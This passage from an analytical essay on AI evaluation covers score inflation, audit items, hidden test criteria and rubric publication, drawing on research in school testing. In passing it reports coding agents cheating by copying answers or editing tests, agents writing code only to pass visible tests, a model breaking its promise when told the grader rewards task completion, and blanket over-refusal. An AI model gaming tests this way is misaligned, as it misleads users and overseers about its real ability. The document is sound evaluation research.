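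Equal improvement is hard to judge when the two sets start at different levels. Suppose the audit criteria were easy and the model went from 90% to 94% on them. Subtracting that gain from the 20-point gain on the familiar criteria gives 16 points of inflation. But the model had little room to improve on the audit criteria, and those 4 points eliminated 40% of its failures. Testing specialists often compare odds instead of percentages. The odds of success on the audit criteria rose from 9 to about 15.7, a factor of 1.74. The same factor would take the familiar criteria from 60% to about 72%, leaving only 8 points of inflation. In the original example, where both sets started near 60%, the two methods give almost the same answer, so it helps to choose audit criteria that are about as hard as the familiar ones.

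### When to add the audit items

This calculation needs a baseline from before anyone prepared. In schools, the main difficulty is getting this baseline, because test designers don't know at the start of a testing programme which patterns teachers will exploit. By the time they know, the scores may already be inflated.

The usual method of comparing scores across years makes this worse. A testing agency repeats some of last year's questions, called linking questions, and uses the results to put both years on one scale. If pupils do better on the linking questions, the agency concludes that they have improved. But if teachers have drilled pupils on questions like these, the procedure builds the inflation into the scale. Audit items introduced at this point then look harder than they are, because the scale overstates the ability of the pupils answering them.

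Koretz and Béguin describe five ways to combine audit items with linking questions.

| When the audit items appear | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same items from the first year | Provides a baseline | Designers have to guess what people will exploit, and teachers may come to recognise the items |
| Several sets tried out in the first year, then used in rotation | Provides a baseline and is harder to prepare for | Designers still have to guess |
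| Added after two or more years | Can target patterns that teachers are known to use | Cannot measure inflation that happened earlier |
| Some from the first year and others later | The early items connect the later ones to the original scale | Takes up more of the test, and fails if the early items become inflated |
| Added later, and also given to pupils elsewhere who face no pressure on this test | Supplies the missing baseline | Expensive, and pupils elsewhere may have a different curriculum or not try |

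The last design can mislead if students' effort depends on the type of question. Koretz and Béguin mention a high-school trial in which most students didn't answer the difficult written questions. If students elsewhere skip audit items that look hard, the items will seem harder than they are. Researchers would then attribute a gap to difficulty when it was due to score inflation.

Evaluators of AI models can often get a baseline much more easily. Nobody can test this year's pupils as they were before their teachers saw the old papers, but an evaluator who still has access to an old model can give it audit questions written today. If the evaluator kept the old model's answers, a judge can grade them with new criteria without running the old model again. The evaluator can therefore wait to see which habits models acquire and still measure how common those habits were before.

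This works only if the old model dates from before developers began preparing for the rubric, and such a model may be unavailable because companies withdraw models. Criteria written late can also be biased against the new model. If the evaluator bases them on faults in the new model's worst answers, the new model is bound to do badly on those answers. The evaluator should draw the criteria from patterns in the main rubric, or at least apply them to fresh questions.

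### Three trials in New York

Koretz and colleagues tried out audit items in New York State's mathematics tests for grades 4, 7 and 8 to find out whether the items could detect score inflation. They weren't trying to measure it, because the scores were already known to be badly inflated.

In the first trial, the researchers put six audit items into each version of a separate test the state used to try out new questions. The samples of pupils were small, and the pupils may not have tried very hard. The second trial used the real state tests and had many more pupils, but the state allowed at most four audit items per version. The third trial was unplanned and came about because the state responded to concerns about score inflation by lengthening its tests and adding questions on standards it had never tested. The researchers treated those questions as audit items.

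For the first two trials, the researchers looked for gaps at each stage of test construction. Some audit items covered material from NAEP or Massachusetts's standards that New York's standards left out. Others covered New York standards that had never been tested, broadened a narrowly worded standard, or presented a familiar topic in an unfamiliar way. Most of the audit items came from existing tests such as NAEP and the international survey TIMSS. Items from outside New York's standards are the easiest to object to, since schools could fairly say they were never asked to teach that material.

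The researchers had no results from the first year of the testing programme, when score inflation would presumably have been zero, so they couldn't tell whether pupils did worse on the audit questions because of inflation or because those questions were harder. Instead, they used differences in differences, comparing the gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions across groups of pupils.

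The main comparison involved pupils who had scored up to three points below the "Proficient" level the year before. Schools had good reason to concentrate on these pupils, because a few more marks would improve the school's results. Suppose these pupils get 70% of the ordinary questions right and 56% of the audit items, while other pupils get 75% and 65%. The gaps are 14 and 10 points. Nobody knows how much of the 10-point gap is due to the audit items being harder, but both groups answer the same questions, so difficulty alone shouldn't produce the extra 4 points. This assumes that the audit items aren't especially hard for pupils near the boundary for some unrelated reason.

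The table shows the results for the versions of the test that were reliable enough to analyse.

| Grade | Versions analysed | Versions with a clearly larger gap for pupils just below Proficient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 |

The grade 4 results are good evidence that the method can work. The evidence from grade 7 is weaker. In grade 8, one version from the second trial showed almost no difference, and the two from the first trial showed no clear pattern. Poverty and ethnicity, which earlier research had linked to test preparation, gave weaker results. In the third trial, for instance, the relationship with poverty in grade 4 was only about a third as strong as the one with being just below Proficient.

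Koretz and colleagues had to drop nearly half the versions because the gap for an individual pupil was almost pure noise. Reliability measures how much of the variation in a score reflects real differences between pupils, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scores on the two parts of a test vary equally widely, the reliability of the difference between them is

**(average reliability of the two parts − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation)**

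Suppose the ordinary questions have a reliability of 0.9, a short set of audit items has a reliability of 0.4, and scores on the two correlate at 0.55. The average of the two reliabilities is 0.65, so the difference between the scores has a reliability of only (0.65 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55), or 0.22. The researchers required a reliability of only 0.05, and many versions still fell below it. Yet more than half of the rejected versions had a statistically significant result in the expected direction, for pupils just below Proficient or for schools with many such pupils.

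Testing more pupils wouldn't have solved this, because the worst shortage was of audit items. Someone evaluating an AI model can use hundreds of audit items, since fatigue doesn't limit how many a model can answer, but writing them is the main work.

Some of the audit items were probably too similar to the ordinary ones. The researchers had kept the differences small so that any gap would be easier to interpret, and in most of the grade 7 versions the two kinds of question were about equally hard. The third trial failed in grade 8 for a different reason. It had plenty of audit items, but the whole test had become harder that year, and the researchers suspect that the state had made the ordinary questions less predictable too, which may have left little inflation for the audit items to detect. When an audit finds no inflation, the evaluator therefore needs to know whether the audit was capable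 of detecting it.

Evaluators can check whether an audit works by trying it on scores known to be inflated. Koretz and colleagues chose New York for that reason, and their null results led them to conclude that researchers need to learn much more about designing audit items. An AI evaluator could create a case of known inflation by training one copy of a model on the familiar criteria, then check whether the audit detects the inflation.

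Koretz and Béguin describe an earlier analysis of Kentucky's state tests that used a similar idea without special audit items. Kentucky reused some questions, so Koretz and Barron checked whether schools with the largest gains did unusually well on the reused questions compared with the new ones. They found no relationship in reading and a modest one in three of four mathematics comparisons. The new questions resembled the reused ones, so preparation may have helped with both and hidden part of the effect.

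### Alternatives to audit items

*Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick, 2010), a reply to Koretz and Béguin's proposal, discusses computerised adaptive testing. An adaptive test with a large and varied pool of questions is harder to predict, which leaves less score inflation to audit. Koretz and Béguin had considered making the whole test unpredictable but thought it impractical, because it would take too many new questions and make it hard to compare one year with another. The comparison problem is smaller for AI models, because an evaluator can give old and new models the same fresh questions, although the cost of writing them remains.

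In *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*, Briggs (2010) prefers experiments to audits. A good experiment can identify a cause, which an audit can only suggest. For example, researchers could give old test papers to a random half of a group of schools and compare the two halves' gains on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Few school systems would want to take part, but a developer can train two copies of a model, one with rubric scores as the reward and one without, as in the experiments on rubric-based training.

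An outside evaluator usually can't run that experiment on a commercial model, because only the company controls the training. Audit items don't require that control, so they are likely to remain the more practical tool for outsiders. They also suit outsiders because, as Koretz and Béguin point out, an audit can reduce reported gains or leave them unchanged, but can't increase them. Koretz and Béguin conclude that audits will need either a change of policy or an independent body with no stake in rising scores.

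### Audits of AI models

GSM1k, an early audit of this kind from 2024, used new arithmetic word problems written to match GSM8K, a popular public test, in style and difficulty. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. The audit could therefore separate models that had learned arithmetic from those that had partly learned the test. It would be little use for comparing today's leading models, because grade-school arithmetic is too easy for them.

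GSM1k changed the questions but kept their style, so it could detect memorised problems but not a general weakness that both sets shared. *SpecBench*, from May 2026, makes a larger change by giving coding agents visible tests for a program's individual features and then running hidden tests that combine those features. An agent that has built working software should pass both, but one that has written just enough code for each visible test is likely to fail the hidden ones.

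The difference between the two scores grows with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile, which describes bad cases rather than typical ones, it grows by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, or about 8 points for each doubling.

The gap could arise even if agents aren't gaming the visible tests. If each feature works 95% of the time and faults in different features are independent, a test that combines five features will succeed 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the time, which is 18 points lower. Features can interfere with one another in more ways in larger programs, so honest mistakes could also produce a gap that grows with program size.

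To separate the explanations, researchers could give some agents the same jobs without the visible tests and run both sets of tests on the results. If the gap between simple and combined tests is just as large for these agents, difficulty is the better explanation. If the gap is much larger for agents that saw the tests, access to them is probably the cause. The New York comparison used the same method, but with pressure on certain pupils instead of access to tests. Researchers can also inspect the code, as Ma and colleagues did with the agents' data tables.

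The gap means that the visible score overstates how well the program works, whether the agent cut corners or made honest mistakes. A customer who buys the software because it passed the visible tests is equally badly off either way. The cause matters more for deciding what to change, because better programming skills might not stop an agent from cutting corners.

*EvilGenie*, from November 2025, compared ways of catching coding agents that cheat. Its tasks let an agent copy the expected answers into its code or edit the tests. A language model that read the agent's work was good at recognising clear cases of cheating. Adding held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which should expose copied answers, did little to improve detection.

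That result is about detecting cheating, which is narrower than measuring inflation. Copied answers and ordinary bugs can both cause a program to fail a held-out test, while a judge that reads the code can often tell them apart. However, the judge can't easily estimate how many points of a score are inflation, and it may miss a program that looks sensible but works only in the tested cases. So an evaluator who wants to know how far to trust a score still needs the held-out tests.

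Audits can also show which kind of training produces improvements that last outside the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes experiments with older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. One test checked whether the model misbehaved in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, a task quite unlike the test, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

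Without the audits, training on similar cases would have looked like a success. The result closely fits the pattern of score inflation. However, good behaviour is a very broad domain, and the audits also cover only a sample of it. They can show that an improvement failed to carry over to certain other situations, but passing them wouldn't prove that it had carried over to all the rest.

### How an audit wears out

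An audit works because nobody has prepared for it, and using its results can remove that advantage. The mildest case is when a developer uses audit scores to choose between versions of a model. A score of 65% based on 800 independent judgements has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the developer has ten equally good versions, and luck affects each score separately, the version with the highest score will look about 2.6 points better than it is.

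Training on what an audit reveals does more damage. In the earlier example, a developer raises four of a domain's ten skills, the ones the rubric checks, from 50% to 90%. An audit of two other skills shows that they are still at 50%, so the estimated inflation is 40 points. The developer then trains those two skills to 90% as well. When the evaluator repeats the audit, both sets of skills have gained 40 points, so the estimate falls to zero. But the other four skills are still at 50%, so the domain average has risen by only 24 points, to 74%. The rubric score has risen by 40, which leaves 16 points of inflation that the audit can no longer detect.

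The developer was right to fix the two skills, and doing so improved the model. But the audit has become part of what the developer trains for, so it now provides no more information about the remaining four skills than the original rubric did.

Rotation can delay this. In Koretz and Béguin's second design, the agency tries out several sets of audit items in the first year and then uses one set at a time. Someone evaluating AI models could similarly grade an early model on every set, then switch to a new set whenever a developer has acted on the results of the last. The sets should test different things, or a developer who learns the pattern of one could prepare for the next. Obscure audit items have some natural protection, since practising something that rarely comes up brings little benefit.

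Evaluators can also keep an audit useful for longer by revealing less about its results. Schools in England learn little from the National Reference Test because they never receive their own results. A model evaluator could publish the estimated score inflation without saying which audit criteria a model failed. This is harder for a company that audits its own models, because the people who see the failures may work alongside the people who can fix them. After fixing a failure, the company needs unused audit criteria to test whether the fix also works on cases other than those that exposed the problem.

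## Deciding what to hide and what to publish

Fresh questions and audits both depend on secrecy, but people who can't see the criteria can't learn from them or correct them. Economists have studied when hiding part of a test is worth it, and their answers depend on what the people being tested know and want.

### Hidden questions and the cost of learning

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exam questions to police patrols. When the police have too few cars to deter speeding everywhere, drivers who don't know where the cars are may decide that the risk of being caught is small enough to speed on every road. If the police announce the locations, drivers at least slow down there.

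A pupil in this kind of model knows the syllabus, the number of topics on the test and the reward for a correct answer, and learns a topic only if the expected reward exceeds the effort. Suppose the test covers 20 of the 100 topics on the syllabus, and each correct answer is worth 10. If the school keeps the tested topics secret, learning any one topic is worth 2 on average. A pupil who needs an effort of 1 to learn a topic will then learn all 100, but would learn only the 20 tested topics if the school announced them. Announcing them helps a pupil who needs an effort of 5 per topic, who will learn those 20 but would learn nothing under secrecy. In a class of these two kinds of pupil, secrecy produces more learning overall if more than a fifth need an effort of only 1.

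A developer might similarly ignore a skill that takes months of expert work to improve and has only a small chance of appearing on a test. An evaluator who badly wants that skill to improve may do better to announce that the test will include it. Raising the test's stakes would also work, but it would make cheating more tempting.

### Hidden weights

In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study a worker who knows what the employer will measure but not how much each measure will count. The worker has two tasks and finds one easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The employer wants a reasonable balance between the tasks, while the worker wants high pay and little effort, and dislikes risk.

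If the employer publishes the weights, the worker can concentrate on the easier task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no simple weighted formula, or choice between several, will get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. They instead suggest publishing two formulas and tossing a coin to decide which one applies. Suppose one formula gives the two tasks weights of 3 and 1, and the other gives them weights of 1 and 3. A worker who puts 10 units of effort into a single task will earn either 30 or 10, while one who splits the effort evenly will earn 20 under either formula. The average is 20 in both cases, so a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to split the effort.

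Some published formula does better than the coin toss if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker isn't averse enough to risk, or if the employer gains too little from having effort balanced across the tasks. Even when the coin toss works, the employer has to pay the worker more to make up for the uncertainty.

AI companies may not mind this kind of risk, because a developer who can test several versions of a model and publish only the best result benefits from variation in scores. In the example, two versions that each specialised in a different task would guarantee a score of 30. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, and published only the strongest. Hiding the weights would work better if the evaluator published every result.

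Ederer and colleagues also restrict the employer to simple formulas, partly because workers struggle with complicated ones. They note that a more complicated public formula could, in theory, achieve the same result as the coin toss for less money. An AI company can handle complicated formulas, so an evaluator who wants balance could announce that a model's final score will be its lowest score on any measure.

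### Uncertain acceptance

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study yes-or-no decisions such as university admissions. Applicants know the published chance of acceptance at each score and want a place if it is worth the effort and expense of getting it. They can raise their scores, for instance by retaking a test, but this doesn't make them better qualified.

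In one example, a university scores applicants from 1 to 100, and those with a true score of at least 50 are qualified. Raising a score by one point takes effort equal to a third of the value of a place, so applicants will raise theirs by at most two points. If the university sets its cut-off at 52, it accepts all the qualified applicants and no others, but those with true scores of 50 and 51 have to raise their scores to get in. With one applicant at each score, these two together waste effort equal to the value of a whole place.

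Now suppose the university accepts applicants with a score of 49 a third of the time, those with 50 two thirds of the time, and everyone with 51 or more. An extra point never raises the chance of acceptance by more than a third, so raising a score is never worth the effort. The university makes two thirds of a mistake on average, but nobody wastes any effort.

This arrangement is hard to maintain. If nobody has inflated a score, the university can see who is qualified and would do better to accept everyone with 50 or more. Applicants who expect this will start inflating their scores again. Braverman and Garg therefore suggest that using noisier information may be easier than keeping a promise to decide at random. An evaluator of models is similarly tempted to replace an awkward random draw of questions with a more convenient one.

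Braverman and Garg assume that preparation is pure waste. That fits coaching, such as training a model to open every answer with a firm verdict, but not teaching a model when a symptom is urgent after reading a medical rubric. For criteria like those in the medical rubric, Lazear's question of how to get the most learning is more relevant.

In all three models, people know everything that might count, but not what will count this time. This supports hiding a random selection from a known list. It gives much less support for hiding the list itself, because developers can't prepare for a skill unless they suspect it matters.

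### What students gain from seeing the criteria

*Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and self-Efficacy* (Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) combined 21 studies comparing students who used rubrics with students who did not. The students with rubrics did 0.57 standard deviations better on average (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.83). Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can mean that disappointing results went unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.45 if the bias was moderate and 0.33 if it was severe. An effect of 0.45 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 67th percentile.

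Results varied widely, and the researchers estimate that a new study could find anything from a loss of 0.56 to a gain of 1.70. The rubric may not be the only cause of the gains, since every study also had students assess their own or each other's work. Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025) found in *Using rubrics for formative purposes* that in the most successful studies, teachers explained the rubric and students revised their work after feedback or self-assessment.

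Clear criteria can also narrow what students do. *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress* (Torrance, Colley and colleagues, 2005) draws on interviews with 237 learners and 95 people involved in assessing them, in schools, colleges, workplaces and adult education. Clearer criteria helped more learners to stay on their courses and gain qualifications. But tutors coached them closely through repeated drafts, and some workplace assessors asked leading questions to draw out the required evidence. In *Assessment as learning?*, Torrance (2007) concludes that "criteria compliance" was replacing learning. Vermont's teachers had taught to the rubric in a similar way.

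Panadero and colleagues consider the evidence for this kind of criticism weak and mostly anecdotal. Torrance's interviews are more than anecdotes, but they can't show how much learning the students lost. Panadero and colleagues acknowledge that the studies of rubrics have a related weakness, because rubrics were also used to measure the improvement, and this may have enlarged the effect. Some of the gain could come from students fitting their work to the criteria. A separate test that nobody had prepared for would help settle this.

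Evaluators could also publish practice questions with complete rubrics. If those rubrics share criteria with the test, it matters whether the shared criteria reward good work.

vEnhance (2024), in *Against exploitable rubrics*, offers a way to decide. The author, a mathematics olympiad coach, calls a rubric exploitable if knowing it encourages contestants to do anything other than solve more problems. Under traditional olympiad marking, solving either half of a problem might earn 2 points out of 7, so finishing it was usually the best plan. Newer schemes often add up points for separate steps. One gave a point at the 2018 International Mathematical Olympiad for proving that no term of a certain sequence could be zero. A coach who reads that will tell students to collect similar points on problems they don't expect to solve. The author publishes the rubrics for his own contest because he believes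 that students can't exploit them, but would hesitate to publish the Olympiad's.

### Requirements the task never mentions

A model can fail a hidden criterion because the task was badly worded. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a well-known set of programming tasks, covering the 27.6% that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, some tests required particular details of the code or checked for functions that the task didn't mention.

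Rubrics can have the same fault. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists examples such as requiring something the user didn't request, assuming a country or audience the prompt doesn't specify, or accepting only one software library when others would work. If a user asks for code that reads a spreadsheet file, a fair rubric checks that the code reads the file correctly, whichever library it uses.

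One remedy is to allow only criteria that come from the prompt. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing and improving rubrics, applies this rule when it fills gaps in a rubric. The rule prevents many unfair criteria, but applied strictly it would also remove some of the most valuable ones. Part of the job was to notice that the person with the encrypted vault in *HelpBench* needed to know whether the original files were recoverable, and that the manager in *KWBench* needed a plan that would stand up in court, though neither asked.

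Evaluators could instead ask several specialists to do the task without the rubric. If nine out of ten mention that the files are recoverable, a model that leaves this out has made a mistake. If only two do, the criterion may be one expert's preference. On a very hard task, even good specialists may miss the point, so it is better to explain it to them afterwards and ask whether they should have caught it. Requirements about names and formats don't need this check, because the evaluator can state them in the task.

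### Principles that models are supposed to learn

Some criteria are public because developers want models to learn them. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. If a model follows these documents because it learned them in training, the training has worked. Hiding the principles would defeat their purpose and keep outsiders from debating whether they are good.

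An evaluator who publishes the criteria can still hide the situations in which a model has to apply them. Learner drivers study a public rule book, but they don't choose the route or the traffic on their test. Reciting a principle, or following it in the published examples, is weak evidence of what a model will do elsewhere. In Anthropic's experiments with older Claude models, training on cases like those in a test improved the test results but not the results of separate audits.

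A good test also needs cases where a principle seems to apply but doesn't. Suppose the principle is to refuse requests that would help someone commit a burglary. A model that refuses every question about locks will get full marks on requests from burglars, but it will also turn away people locked out of their own homes. An evaluator who reports results for the two kinds of request separately can tell good judgement from blanket refusal.

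It is harder to find out whether the model would behave the same way if it thought nobody was grading it. The late o3 snapshot broke its promise far more often after reading that the grader rewarded only finishing the task. An evaluator with access to the training could repeat that experiment with a published principle, giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. If both copies follow the principle equally often, their adherence probably doesn't depend on pleasing the grader. An evaluator without that access can only make test cases resemble ordinary use as closely as possible.

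### When one organisation controls the rubric

If a single organisation writes a rubric, keeps it secret and applies it, outsiders have to trust its honesty and competence. Truong and colleagues worry that a company that sells access to its test, or advice on how to do well, might shape the test to favour its customers. Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to developers. Even if Scale AI treats everyone fairly, customers whose training data resembles the test may have an advantage that outsiders cannot measure.

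Developers who write their own tests have a more direct conflict of interest. The Decoder reports that OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and is now building private tests. It also points out that OpenAI might gain from discrediting a test on which leaked answers make its rivals look good. The faults may still be real, and other people can check them because the old tests are public, but they won't be able to check the new tests in the same way.

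Honest mistakes may be the more common problem. Zhang and colleagues had both a model-written rubric and the answers, so they could show that the rubric rewarded an invented interest rate. If that rubric had been secret, a model that asked for the missing rate would have lost marks without anyone knowing why.

Reviewers need to see a variety of answers and the judge's verdicts as well as the rubric, because reading the rubric alone doesn't always reveal its faults. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a new column in one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the other sheets. A criterion against modifying the other sheets looks clear, but if an answer changes only their formatting, judges might disagree about whether that counts as a modification.

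An evaluator working alone can find some errors by checking the criteria that strong models keep failing, which is roughly how OpenAI chose the tasks for its audit. This won't catch a criterion that wrong answers can satisfy, because the high scores give the evaluator no reason to check it.

### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues' proposal to keep a test's content private and publish its design is an attempt to limit this loss of scrutiny. They compare five existing tests:

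| Test | What is private | What is public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, for college admission | Questions in current use | Specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades | AI companies can log questions far more easily than students can memorise them |
| NIST's face recognition test | The test images, often even after the test | Procedures, error rates and detailed reports | Outsiders learn little about the specific tasks |
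| SEAL | Questions and scoring thresholds | Broad categories and a general account of the method | Scale AI also sells training data |
| HELM, Stanford's collection of language model tests | Very little, apart from some medical material | Questions, answers, scoring programs and known limitations | Developers can train on the questions |
| Chatbot Arena | New questions, until users ask them | The ranking formula and voting data | Developers can optimise for the formula and choose which versions to publish |

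Truong and colleagues consider the SAT a good but imperfect model. They trust NIST's test largely because a government institute with no commercial stake runs it. HELM is the easiest to check and to prepare for, while SEAL is close to the hardest on both counts. Chatbot Arena shows that unpredictable questions give limited protection if developers know exactly how votes determine the ranking.

These cases illustrate the choices, but they don't show that the proposed division produces more accurate scores, because the tests also differ in many other ways, including who runs them and what they measure. Only Chatbot Arena depends mainly on open-ended judgements of language models, and it uses votes instead of a rubric.

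### Where a rubric belongs

It's unclear which side of this division a rubric falls on, because it contains both general standards and the particular facts a good answer needs. Truong and colleagues count the rule for matching answers to an answer key as private content, but they include scoring criteria in the design they want to make public. A multiple-choice test is easy to divide, because an evaluator can explain that each question has one right answer without revealing which one it is.

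If the public design for the vault rubric stated that answers should be well organised, concise and professional, it would reveal only the criteria about delivery, on which the sample answer had already earned full marks. Stating that the test measures accurate security advice would not tell a developer that moving a file into a vault leaves a recoverable copy behind.

*GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test of how well models handle professional workbooks, describes its rubrics more fully. Each has 3 to 30 criteria, about 11 on average, and an answer passes only if it meets them all. The paper sorts the criteria by form and illustrates them with examples from public tasks. One criterion requires the answer to name the correct sheet. A developer can learn from this what kind of fact the rubrics check, but still has to find the fact in each new workbook.

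A general description of a test gives away more when the test measures whether a model notices something unprompted. Once developers know that every task in *KWBench* has a hidden problem, they can train a model to look for one everywhere. That might make the model more useful, or it might produce many false alarms. The evaluator could find out which by adding tasks where the obvious approach is correct.

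Some validity studies are also safe to publish. *HelpBench* reports how closely its automated judge agrees with human experts, and those correlations would reveal nothing about a secret criterion. A study of whether scores predict users' success would also be safe. But experts have to read a whole rubric to judge whether it leaves out anything important. Mahmoud and colleagues needed access to their medical rubrics to calculate that about 90% of the weight rewarded inclusion.

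The evaluator could calculate and publish that percentage without releasing the criteria. Critics would then know that the test barely penalises false statements, but so would developers, who might train their models to write longer answers. The best response is to correct the imbalance before publishing the figure, since a developer who receives enough scores may discover the imbalance anyway.

### Publishing old rubrics and trusting a custodian

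Once an evaluator has retired a set of questions, it can publish them with their rubrics, the models' answers and the judge's verdicts. Outsiders can then find mistakes, and the evaluator can correct the old scores. The corrections come too late for anyone who has already chosen a model, but expecting to publish gives the evaluator a reason to be careful.

An evaluator could still alter a rubric before publishing it. To show that it has not, it can add a long random string to the rubric before the test and run the result through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. It publishes the code immediately, and the rubric and string once the rubric is retired. Anyone can then recalculate the code, and a change to even one weight would produce a different result. The random string prevents developers from checking guesses about the rubric against the code.

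If the evaluator publishes only some of its old criteria, it should choose them at random. Suppose reviewers examine 500 criteria chosen this way from a much larger set and find 25 faulty ones. They can estimate that about 5% of the whole set is faulty, with a margin of about 2 points. If the evaluator had released only its best criteria, the reviewers couldn't use them to estimate how much of the whole set is faulty.

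Old rubrics also help developers predict new ones. vEnhance observes that seeing 100 past rubrics by the same author is much like knowing the next one, and teachers in Texas learned a lot from old test papers. The evaluator can limit this by changing which skills it tests, as the *Strategic Evaluation* model recommends, and by dropping any recurring criterion that rewards a habit instead of good work. Some researchers would publish everything immediately and rely on a constant supply of new questions, which is more practical for arithmetic problems than for questions that each need a rubric from an expert.

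An independent custodian could protect a rubric while it is in use. In NIST's face recognition test, companies submit their software and NIST runs it on images the companies don't have. Many AI companies would be reluctant to hand over their best models, so a custodian might have to send the companies the questions. But it could keep the criteria to itself by grading the answers with an open-weight model on its own computers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, agreed with medical experts about as well as the leading commercial models did.

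A custodian with no stake in the results could keep a developer from seeing the rubric and prevent the rubric's author from changing it. But the custodian might not know whether the medical or legal criteria were right, so outside specialists would still have to read them under a confidentiality agreement, and each additional reader would increase the risk of a leak.
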